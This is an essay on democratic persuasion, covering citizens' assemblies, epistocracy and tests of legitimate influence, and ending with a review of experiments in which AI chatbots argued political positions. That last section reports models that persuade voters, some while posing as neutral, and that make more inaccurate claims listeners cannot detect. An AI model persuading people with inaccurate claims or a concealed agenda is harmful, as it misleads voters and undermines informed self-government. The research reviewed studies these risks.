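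Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion in 2016 and 2017. Sixty-four percent of members voted to allow abortion for any reason, a more liberal position than most politicians then held. In 2018, 66.4 percent of voters backed repeal of the ban. In France, about three-quarters of a convention of 184 citizens supported some form of assisted dying in 2023. The National Assembly passed a bill to allow it at first reading in May 2025.

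Politicians still decide what happens to a recommendation. A later Irish assembly proposed changes to what the constitution says about families and care. The government put its own, weaker wording on care to a referendum in March 2024, and about three-quarters of voters rejected it.

### America in One Room

The best-known recent deliberative poll is America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 people answered the same surveys but stayed home.

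Fishkin and his colleagues reported the results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 percent, and Democratic support for giving every child a government bond at birth fell from 62 to 21 percent. Members of each party also felt much warmer towards the other. Opinions in the control group moved far less, so events in the news can't explain the changes.

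The weekend combined briefing papers, experts, moderators and time with friendly strangers, and the comparison can't separate their effects. People who agree to spend four days discussing politics may also be unusually open to persuasion. Participants answered the second survey before they went home, after spending days with people they might not want to disappoint.

A change of opinion is also not necessarily an improvement. Lupia, in *Necessary Conditions for Improving Civic Competence*, argues that reported changes in belief are no direct evidence that people have become more competent. To show greater competence, a researcher would have to define a task, such as picking the candidate closest to one's own views, and test whether people now do it better. Two parties can also move closer together by making the same mistake.

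Lupia's other conditions are that people pay attention to new information, remember it in a form that suits the task, and act on it when the time comes, even if older habits have served them well. A panel can secure its members' attention for a weekend, but it has much less influence over whether they remember and use the information when they vote a year later.

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and his colleagues returned to the same people about a year after the Texas weekend. Participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted in 2020. The researchers attribute this to a lasting increase in political engagement. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that participants remembered what experts had told them about topics such as visas.

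Fishkin's group has also looked for a cheaper way to reach more people. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes a deliberative poll on climate and energy in which 962 people met in small groups by video, with software moderating the discussion instead of a person. These participants also changed their opinions substantially compared with a control group of 671. Software could let far more people take part, but each would still have to give up many hours.

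### Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review

Oregon tries to pass on what a citizens' panel learns to voters who weren't on it. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, first held in 2010, about two dozen voters chosen by lot spend four or five days studying one measure on the state ballot. They question independent experts and the campaigns for and against the measure, then write a one-page statement of the most important facts and the best arguments on each side. The state prints this statement in the pamphlet it mails to every household with a registered voter.

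One of the first panels studied Measure 73, which set a 25-year minimum sentence for certain repeat sex offenders and longer jail terms for repeat drunk drivers. Long sentences for such crimes were popular, but 21 of the 24 panellists opposed the measure after five days of study. They warned, among other things, that it could apply to offenders as young as 15.

John Gastil and his colleagues then ran an online experiment with about 400 Oregon voters, which they describe in *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (2018). About two-thirds of those who had not seen the panel's statement supported the measure, compared with about 40 percent of those assigned to read it. In a similar experiment in 2012, on a measure that would send some corporate tax refunds to schools, people who read the panel's statement learned more than those who read the state's official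 explanation.

Such learning doesn't seem to depend on people hearing what they want to hear. Kristinn Már and John Gastil found in *Tracing the Boundaries of Motivated Reasoning* (2020) that panel statements made voters' factual beliefs more accurate even when the facts were awkward for their side. Many party supporters don't accept awkward facts in this way when they judge the state of the economy.

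Measure 73 nevertheless passed with 57 percent of the vote. Fewer than half of Oregon's voters had heard of the review by election day, and many of those who had didn't read the statement. If a third of voters read it and their support fell by 27 points, as it did in the experiment, total support would fall by only nine points. The experiment measures the statement's effect on people who read it, but most voters must decide whether to spend time reading it, as they do with any other political information.

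### Who chooses the experts?

Whoever chooses a panel's witnesses and edits its briefing papers could mislead its members with facts alone, like the politician who commissioned the partial survey for the hospital. Drawing members by lot doesn't prevent this. A panel of ordinary citizens may even be easier to steer than a legislature, because its members are new to the subject and leave when the panel ends.

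Organisers usually reply that they let rivals watch each other. Both campaigns address an Oregon panel, and a deliberative poll's advisers come from opposing sides. This is Milgrom and Roberts's argument, with the same limits. It works well when an omission hurts one side, but not when both sides would rather leave a fact out, or when one side is much poorer or refuses to take part. Letting panellists call their own witnesses helps, as does publishing everything they hear so that outsiders can point out what is missing.

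The influence of whoever sets the question is harder to guard against. British Columbia's government asked its assembly how votes should become seats, so members could not have recommended spending the money on hospitals instead. A government can also choose to call assemblies only on subjects where it expects to like the answer. Some supporters of assemblies therefore want citizens to be able to demand one by petition.

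### Why should everyone else defer?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that a panel should not decide for the public, even if its organisers are perfectly fair. Members start out as a sample of the population, but they learn things that the rest of the population hasn't, so their conclusions no longer reflect what the public thinks. If the public must accept those conclusions anyway, Lafont says, it must defer blindly to people it did not choose and cannot remove.

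Supporters reply that voters already defer to parties, newspapers and interest groups, most of which have something to gain. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren suggest in *Two Trust-Based Uses of Minipublics in Democratic Systems* (2012) that busy citizens could use panels as trusted sources of information. A panel meets Lupia and McCubbins's two conditions for persuasion fairly well, because its members have studied the question and most have no career or donors to protect.

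Some voters in British Columbia seem to have reasoned this way. Fred Cutler, Richard Johnston and their colleagues surveyed voters there for *Deliberation, Information, and Trust* (2008) and found that some people who knew little about the proposed voting system supported it because they knew ordinary citizens had designed it.

Lafont replies that panellists can be ordinary citizens without being like a particular voter. When a panel splits, the voter needs to know whether the majority or the minority shares her values, and she can't learn that from the recommendation alone. Three of the 24 panellists on Measure 73 supported it, and a voter who cared about the same things as those three might have been wrong to follow the other 21.

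A small panel is also more likely to misrepresent the public by chance. If 55 percent of the public would support a measure after studying it, a majority of 24 randomly chosen people who studied it and decided independently would still have about a one-in-four chance of opposing it. With 523 people, the chance would be about one in a hundred. Random selection alone is very unlikely to explain a vote of 21 to 3, but panellists who spend five days together don't make up their minds independently. If one persuasive member or one misleading witness convinced most of them, the vote is weaker evidence of what the public would decide after studying the measure.

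Lafont would keep panels but have them help the rest of the public to argue, for example by showing where public opinion rests on a mistake or by giving people grounds to challenge a law. Oregon's review is close to what she has in mind, since it sends voters both sides' reasons and leaves the decision to them. British Columbia's assembly had more power because it set the agenda by writing the proposal, although voters could still reject it. Her objection applies most strongly to plans to let a panel make law without a further vote by the public or its representatives.

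## When persuasion is compatible with self-government

Lafont wouldn't let a panel decide for the public even if it usually decided well. But other philosophers argue that if better-informed people make better decisions, those people should have more power, and then nobody would need to persuade less-informed voters.

### The case for rule by the knowledgeable

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship. The owner, who stands for the people, is bigger and stronger than anyone else on board, but he is slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of sailing. The sailors all want to steer, though none of them has learned how. They beg the owner for the helm, drug him or get him drunk, and then feast on the ship's stores. They call anyone who helps them take the helm from him a true navigator, and they call the one man who has studied the winds and stars a useless stargazer.

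Epistocracy is rule by those who know best. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) breaks the usual argument for it into three claims: political questions have true answers, only a small group knows them, and the people who know them should rule.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right not to be governed by an incompetent electorate. He compares voters to jurors, who also have power over other people. If jurors convicted a man without listening to the evidence, few people would think he had a duty to accept the verdict. Brennan considers several remedies, such as an exam for voters or extra votes for those who know more.

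In *Debating Democracy* (2021), written with the political theorist Hélène Landemore, Brennan favours a scheme in which everyone votes, answers a short quiz and gives details such as their age, income and race. Officials would then estimate how the public would have voted if everyone had got full marks, and that estimate would decide the election. The scheme would use a method like the one in Bartels's study of uninformed voting and share its main weakness, which is that nobody knows whether people who learned the facts would vote like those who already know them. Whoever chose the quiz questions or the statistical method could also change the winner.

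### What makes the expert the boss?

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he denies that this gives them a right to rule, and he calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy".

Estlund debated this with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006). Estlund argued that reasonable citizens could doubt whether economists or college graduates would rule well, and that such doubt makes it wrong to expect everyone to accept their authority. Caplan objected that majorities boss people too. In *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed and said that some bosses are legitimate, but that "because I know best" isn't a good enough reason for bossing people. Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that it is a better reason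 than "because there are more of us". He also thought that requiring general acceptance came close to assuming democracy from the start.

Estlund's best answer is that majority rule requires the losers to obey but not to agree that the winners are wiser, while epistocracy requires those ranked lower to accept a public judgment that other people's opinions count for more. Estlund also doubts that anyone could rank voters fairly. Well-educated voters may share biases that come from being richer than average, and an exam wouldn't reveal them.

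According to Caplan's blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan says he doesn't need to show that experts deserve power, only that incompetent people shouldn't have power over others. We can take a drunk man's car keys without deciding who should drive. But someone still has to decide which voters are incompetent, and reasonable people can disagree about that just as they disagree about who is an expert.

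Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that we need not choose between democracy and epistocracy, because a well-functioning representative democracy already puts better-informed people in charge while avoiding Estlund's objections. Citizens have equal votes and choose the legislators themselves, so no official has to rank the voters. But legislators must persuade voters to re-elect them to keep their power, so this argument works only if they persuade voters fairly.

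### Guardians of nuclear weapons

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that Americans had in practice left decisions about nuclear weapons to a small group of officials and experts, whom he compared to the guardians who rule Plato's ideal city. Rule by the knowledgeable looks hard to avoid in this case because the subject is technical, much of the information is secret, and a president might have only minutes to respond to an attack.

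Dahl replied that guardians would need good moral judgment and a commitment to the public good, as well as technical knowledge. Engineers can estimate how often a missile warning system will give false alarms, but their training doesn't prepare them to judge whether a president should launch on a warning that could be false, before any missiles land, or whether he should kill millions of civilians in retaliation when that can no longer save anyone.

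Robert Dahl didn't claim that the public was ready to answer such questions. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he proposed a "minipopulus" of about a thousand citizens, chosen by lot, who would study one issue for perhaps a year and announce their conclusions. Such a group would be useless during an attack, but it could consider beforehand whether to keep missiles ready to launch on warning of one.

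### Citizens choose the aims, experts choose the means

Michael Walzer made a similar reply to Plato in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). A pilot knows how to reach a port, but he can't use that skill to work out which port the passengers should want to reach. The philosopher Thomas Christiano builds a political system on this idea in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), a chapter in *Deliberative Systems*.

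Christiano wants citizens to choose society's basic aims, including how much of one aim to give up for another. They do this by electing parties that offer different packages of aims. Legislators bargain over these packages, and officials and experts work out how to achieve the aims agreed on. For example, economists should estimate how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, while citizens decide how many lost jobs would be too many. Christiano thinks people learn about their values and interests from everyday life, whereas judging economic theories is a full-time job.

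The arrangement can fail if experts pursue their own aims or if politicians ignore what experts know. Christiano's remedy is a chain of people with overlapping knowledge. An economist can explain most of a theory to a policy analyst, who explains the main points to a legislator's staff or a journalist, who explains them to citizens. Each step loses detail, sometimes the detail needed to choose between two theories. But if a party's leaders ignore the evidence, its own experts can embarrass them or alert its activists, and rival parties have even more reason to point this out.

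Citizens can also correct experts. Their experience sometimes shows that an accepted theory is wrong, and their problems give researchers new questions to study. Flint's residents did something like this when they complained about water that officials had called safe.

Christiano says only that such a system can work, and he admits that existing parties and interest groups don't represent every part of society. Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2017), a philosophy blog, points out that he limits what voters decide without limiting what the government may do. Officials who stop following the voters' aims would still have all of the government's power.

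### How safe should drinking water be?

Christiano's division is hardest to apply when deciding how much risk is acceptable. Suppose ten million people drink water containing a harmful chemical, and the legal limit is 50 units. Cutting the limit to 20 would prevent 25 deaths a year at an annual cost of $100 million, or $4 million per death prevented. Cutting it to 10 would prevent ten more deaths a year for another $150 million, or $15 million each.

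If citizens have decided, through the parties they elect, to spend up to $10 million to prevent a death, the answer is 20 units. That answer combines the experts' estimates with the value citizens put on safety.

But nobody can count ten extra deaths among ten million people, so toxicologists have to estimate them from what happens at much higher doses. One respectable model might give ten deaths, another might give none, based on the assumption that doses below 20 units are harmless, and a third might give 20. Under the third model, the stricter limit would cost $7.5 million per death prevented, and citizens would want it. A toxicologist who uses that model because she would rather overestimate a danger than miss one has made part of the citizens' decision for them.

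Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how much evidence a scientist should require before accepting a claim depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that this judgment can affect even the raw data. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 to see whether dioxin caused cancer, and they counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who most fears missing a danger has reason to count a doubtful slide as cancer.

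Christiano's partial answer is for experts to rule out theories with no serious support and let politicians choose among the rest, even if the politicians can't fully defend their choice. In the water example, the toxicologists would report all three models and the limit each implies. An elected minister would then decide how cautious to be, and voters could hold her responsible. She could also pick the model that gives the limit she already wanted, but if the toxicologists gave her only one number, they would have chosen the model themselves and nobody outside would know.

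Citizens may also lack a settled aim to give the experts. Someone who accepts $10 million per death as a general rule might reject it on learning that most of the victims would be babies in one town. She needs to learn something about the available means before she can say what she wants. Experts therefore have to report back on the likely results and let citizens reconsider, which gives the experts another chance to influence citizens' aims.

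### Three tests of legitimate influence

Under what might be called the *informed-choice test*, influence is legitimate if citizens would have made the same decision with better information. Bartels's estimates of fully informed voting and Lupia's definition of competence both use this standard. Druckman (2013), in *Pathologies of Studying Public Opinion, Political Communication, and Democratic Responsiveness*, describes manipulation as moving people's preferences against their interests and notes that many researchers define interests as what people would want with full information.

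Druckman doubts that this standard works. Researchers don't agree on which facts citizens need or how to measure whether they know them. He also describes a month-long experiment about universal health care. People were first randomly assigned to read one strong argument, either for or against it. Over the next two weeks, some read the same argument again, while others chose what to read and mostly chose material that agreed with it. In the final week, both groups rejected the opposing argument. People who had read the same two arguments could therefore end up on opposite sides depending on which they read first, so there may be no single choice that an informed citizen would make.

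Under the *open-method test*, influence is legitimate if citizens would accept the speaker's method of persuasion once they saw it. Immanuel Kant proposed a related principle in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if they depend on secrecy.

The test is relevant to modern elections because, as Mansbridge (2003) argues in *Rethinking Representation*, many representatives try to do what voters will approve of at the next election instead of what they promised at the last one. This gives them time and a motive to change voters' minds. Mansbridge calls it education when they do so with arguments on the merits that serve voters' interests, and manipulation when they lead voters to act against their interests without recognising it. Her distinction therefore also depends on what voters' interests are, but a speaker who is willing to explain their method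 in public has probably not used trickery. In another article, Mansbridge argues that citizens and politicians should communicate with and educate each other between elections, because the threat of losing office is not enough to hold politicians to account.

The philosopher Philip Pettit cares most about what people can do after a decision. He thinks someone is unfree if another person can interfere in her life at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master is still a slave. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he argues that citizens must share control of the government equally and be able to contest what it does. Those who lose should be able to see the result as bad luck rather than the work of someone with power over them. Under this *contestability test*, citizens need ways to challenge a decision and a real chance of changing it. Pettit accepts experts having a lot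 of influence, as long as citizens can challenge them.

### A bridge and a missing page

An invented referendum shows how the tests can give different results. Islanders vote on whether to replace their ferries with a toll bridge. The transport department tells every household in a report that the bridge will cut the crossing from 50 minutes to ten, stay open in most storms, and start with a toll of $4, compared with $6 for the ferry. All of this is true. The draft report also explained that the toll would rise to $9 after five years so that taxpayers wouldn't have to pay for the bridge, but an official removed that page because a private poll suggested it would reduce support for the bridge. The bridge wins by 55,000 votes to 45,000.

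Suppose that with the missing page, 9,000 yes voters, mostly daily commuters, would have voted no, and 6,000 no voters who rarely cross and had feared a tax rise would have voted yes. The bridge would still have won, by 52,000 to 48,000, so the electorate passes the informed-choice test. But 15,000 people would have voted differently, and 9,000 of them helped pass something they would have opposed.

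The report fails the open-method test because the department could hardly have told voters that it had left out the toll rise in order to win. Even people who would have voted yes anyway have reason to object, because they will need to rely on the department's next report. If a construction company had sent the same report under its own name, voters would have expected a one-sided case and might have accepted it.

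The result of the contestability test depends on what happens after the referendum. Islanders can force a second vote with 10,000 signatures, and the government can cancel the building contract within a year for $20 million. Four months after the referendum, a newspaper publishes the missing page. Commuters collect the signatures, and this time everyone votes with the page in front of them. The bridge wins again, by 52,000 to 48,000. The commuters can see their loss as ordinary bad luck in a fair vote.

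| Test | Result | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Informed choice | Passes | More than 2,000 extra yes voters switching to no |
| Open method | Fails | Sending the missing page with the report |
| Contestability | Passes | The newspaper finding the page after the ferries had gone |

The official was wrong to remove the page, even though informed voters would still have chosen the bridge. The referendum asked voters to weigh the higher toll, and he decided that they shouldn't. He might say that he did no harm because the bridge would have won anyway, but he removed the page because he feared it might lose.

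The second vote doesn't excuse him either, because it wouldn't have happened without the newspaper. A right to reverse a decision is little use to people who don't know what is wrong with it. But openness alone isn't enough. If the department had sent out the whole report but signed a contract the next morning that nobody could cancel for 99 years, it would have persuaded voters fairly and then taken away their power to reverse the decision.

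The open-method test is the most useful one for a speaker because she can apply it before she speaks. She usually knows whether she is hiding something because it would change her listeners' minds, even though she can't know exactly how informed citizens would vote.

### Wishes that leaders helped to form

Suppose the islands' ministers had spent ten years describing the islanders as "cut off". A woman who once liked the quiet now wants the bridge, even after reading about the toll. Her vote passes the informed-choice test, but the ministers created the preference she is asking them to act on.

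Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, calls the general problem "the dilemma of democratic competence". People form political preferences partly from the messages of politicians who are trying to win, as the studies of party leaders also suggest. Those preferences are supposed to control politicians, but politicians who follow them may only be following views they helped create.

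Disch answers that we shouldn't expect citizens to have settled wishes before politics begins. People who live near a polluting factory may not think of themselves as a group with a shared interest until someone organises them. A leader who gives them a common cause hasn't necessarily taken control of them. Disch would judge a political system by how well it brings out objections from the people it represents, including ones they haven't yet put into words. In the islands, this would mean asking whether people who liked the quiet had a party, newspaper or association that could speak for them.

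In *Deliberative Systems*, Mansbridge and colleagues describe several ways a political system can stop responding to objections. All its parts may share the same prejudice, as they did when the United States interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. One person may control too many of the parts, as Silvio Berlusconi did when he was both prime minister of Italy and the owner of much of its media. Reasons that convince people in one part may also never reach another. Citizens' assemblies in British Columbia and Ontario each proposed a new voting system, but the press in Ontario told readers less about how the assembly worked. The proposal won 37 percent of the vote in Ontario and 58 percent in British Columbia, though the two provinces also differed in other ways.

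Druckman suggests paying less attention to what people think and more to how they form their opinions, especially whether they are trying to be accurate. In experiments, people who expected to have to justify their views weighed arguments more evenly. If the woman on the island had to explain to her neighbours why she wanted the bridge, she might discover that she was only repeating a slogan. But if she could answer their objections, the opinion would be hers, even though she first heard it from a minister.

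These replies show that a leader can influence people's wishes without taking away their self-government. But a government could invite every objection and still do as it liked, so Disch's standard isn't enough without Pettit's. People need to be able to act on their objections as well as express them.

### Can voters use the power they have?

Achen and Bartels doubt that elections give voters much control over governments. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they argue that most people vote according to their social groups and party loyalties, and then adopt opinions to match. Voters do punish governments for bad times, but they judge the economy mostly by the last few months before an election and also punish leaders for things nobody could control. Achen and Bartels estimate that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet.

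Achen and Bartels's most famous example, the 1916 shark attacks in New Jersey, now looks much weaker. In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018), Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall examined every fatal shark attack in the United States between 1872 and 2012 and found little sign that attacks generally cost presidents votes. They also found that the New Jersey result depended heavily on how researchers analyzed the data. Achen and Bartels defended their finding. Their wider case doesn't depend on this example, because much of the evidence for party loyalty and short memories comes from other research.

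Achen and Bartels find that group loyalties also guide educated and well-informed people, who are often better at finding reasons for what their group already believes. This counts against Brennan's hope that a quiz could identify better voters, and Achen and Bartels don't conclude that experts should rule. They still value elections, which settle peacefully who will govern, stop one group from staying in power for ever, and give leaders a reason to tolerate opponents and avoid outrageous behaviour.

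Landemore is much more hopeful about ordinary people's judgment. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a large and varied group can make better decisions than a small group of the cleverest people, because its members make different mistakes. One of the results she uses, from the social scientist Scott Page, is a simple piece of arithmetic:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their guesses

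Suppose the islands' bridge will carry 30,000 cars a day, and three citizens guess 10,000, 30,000 and 44,000. Two of the guesses are badly wrong, but the average of all three is 28,000 because the errors mostly cancel out. If all three citizens have read the same optimistic forecast, they might instead guess 44,000, 46,000 and 48,000, which average 46,000. The group's estimate is now much worse, although no one is further from the truth than the worst guesser was before. A persuasive leader can therefore make a group's collective judgment less accurate by making its members think alike.

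Landemore also relies on a computer model by Lu Hong and Page in which a group of randomly chosen problem-solvers beat a team of the best individuals, because the best ones searched in similar ways and got stuck in the same places. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem behind this result has little to do with diversity. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on which solution is better, but commuters and people who rarely cross the bridge may disagree about it even after they know all the facts.

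Landemore and her critics are partly talking about different situations. Achen and Bartels studied people who cast one vote among millions after a campaign designed to rouse their loyalties. Landemore's argument applies to citizens who have time to talk and a reason to listen, and Oregon's panels and the deliberative polls suggest that many people change their minds under those conditions. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she proposes to give assemblies chosen by lot much of the power that elected parliaments have now, and to let everyone else take part through petitions and referendums.

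Lafont thinks rule by lot repeats the mistake made by epistocrats, who favor rule by experts. According to *Lafont* (2020), a post about her book on the blog Equality by Lot, she regards both as "shortcuts". Landemore's referendums would let people outside an assembly reject a law, but someone from the assembly would have to persuade them before they could vote sensibly.

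## What AI systems do to the opinions of people they advise

Landemore's referendums would need someone to explain each new law to millions of people who weren't in the assembly. An AI chatbot could discuss the law with all of them at once, but could just as easily argue for whichever side its operator chose. Since 2024, researchers have run large experiments to measure how much such conversations change people's opinions.

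### How far people move

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans chat with an AI system about the 2024 presidential election. The system could search the web, and the researchers instructed it at random to argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They told participants that it was neutral and revealed its instructions only afterwards. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with it about the policy or personal quality they cared about most. On a scale from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump), participants who heard the case for Harris and those who heard the case for Trump ended up 2.9 points apart.

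People who initially opposed the chatbot's preferred candidate shifted most. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, report that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

In the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee pointed out that someone who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little. But some people also changed how they said they would vote. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump chatbot.

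Lin and colleagues found larger effects before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people). They used versions of GPT and DeepSeek in both countries and Llama in Canada. People who talked to chatbots on opposite sides ended up about ten points apart in each country. That gap combines the effects of both chatbots, so each one's own effect was probably nearer five points.

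The largest effects came from an experiment with about 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents who talked to a chatbot that favoured the measure ended up 14.8 points more supportive than those who talked to a control chatbot. Among people without a strong view, those who heard the case for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who heard the case against it. Most Americans had held opinions about Trump for years, but few had thought much about psychedelics. Kalla and Broockman had similarly found that ordinary campaign contact works better on ballot measures than in general elections.

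These studies don't show whether a person could have done as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first three experiments, people discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, usually for about 14 minutes. They weren't told whether they were talking to a human or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

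The table shows how many points each human group moved people compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
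| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, no human persuader did better than the AI average.

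In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, though giving away a few pence is much easier than changing one's vote.

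### Facts work better than psychology

A common worry about political AI is that it will study each voter and choose the words most likely to persuade her. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this and other explanations of how AI persuades, in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Nineteen AI models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. One of the most persuasive models, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people's opinions by 11.8 points.

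Giving the AI models information about the person they were talking to added only 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalising the argument added more than one point. These experiments tested only whether tailoring an argument makes it more persuasive to a single listener, so they provide little evidence about the targeting in Titova's model, where a candidate wins by telling each group something different.

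The researchers also randomly assigned the models different strategies. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than having no particular strategy, as did "deep canvassing", in which a persuader asks sympathetic questions and gets people to talk about their own experiences.

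The Canadian and Polish experiments support the same explanation. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between the two sides fell from about ten points to four in Canada and two in Poland.

AI's main advantage over the debaters seems to have been its ability to produce many facts quickly. Its messages in the 2026 study averaged 294 words and began to appear in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

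That test changed the length and speed of the messages along with the number of claims, so it can't completely separate their effects. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. It also helped explain why some human persuaders did better than others.

An organisation can use this advantage without the largest model. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second AI system to predict which reply would change a listener's mind most, then had it choose from at least 12 drafts at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, matching a much larger model from OpenAI. They estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points.

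### More claims and more mistakes

The 2025 study also used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims. The system's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. But the most persuasive models became less accurate when they were told to use a lot of facts.

| Model | Accurate claims under other instructions | Accurate claims when told to use facts |
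|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

Choosing the most persuasive draft also lowered accuracy, but only by about two percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower.

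Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features would move people's opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate. The average system in the study made between five and six claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate. The most persuasive system would therefore make six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average system.

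The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, makes the same point in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. More likely, a model pushed to keep producing facts runs out of accurate ones and starts making false claims.

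This suggests that AI developers could reduce the problem without making their systems useless as advocates. In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate. But an operator who cares only about winning has little reason to choose an accurate model if listeners can't tell which models are accurate.

### When the listener can't check

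Listeners mostly couldn't tell when a persuader's claims were false. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned a lot from false claims, just as they did from accurate ones.

If a voter spent three minutes checking each of the 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, she would need almost two hours. She could check some of them easily, such as the number of hospital beds in her region. But she couldn't judge a claim about how fast a reactor's pipes corrode, even with the safety analysis in front of her.

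A large number of facts may also affect how much a listener trusts the speaker. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, a speaker persuades a listener who thinks the speaker probably shares her interests and may know the subject. The researchers told the Americans in Lin's experiment that the chatbot was neutral, and the number of facts it gave made it look well informed. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, but they can't tell from their data whether this is why more claims persuade. Each claim might add a little persuasion, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener.

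In the 2026 study, AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew relatively little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points).

None of these experiments shows whether people chose more or less competently after talking to AI. Someone who changes her mind after hearing 30 true claims and seven false ones could end up closer to or further from the view she would hold with full information. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found that people can learn a good deal about politics from a chatbot that isn't trying to persuade them (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2026). A chatbot may therefore do net good if it replaces misleading advertisements but net harm if it replaces a careful newspaper.

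### How much of this reaches an election?

Some of the effect lasts for weeks, but most of it seems to disappear within a year. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), about a third of the effect in Lin's American experiment remained after a month. In the 2025 British study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, among people who replied to a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

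*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes the sceptics' case, beginning with the 2024 elections. It found that traditional sources of influence mattered much more than AI in those elections, although many commentators had predicted that AI would do them enormous damage. A shorter version, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, explains that persuading large numbers of people is difficult with any technology, partly because campaigns struggle to reach the people they want to persuade.

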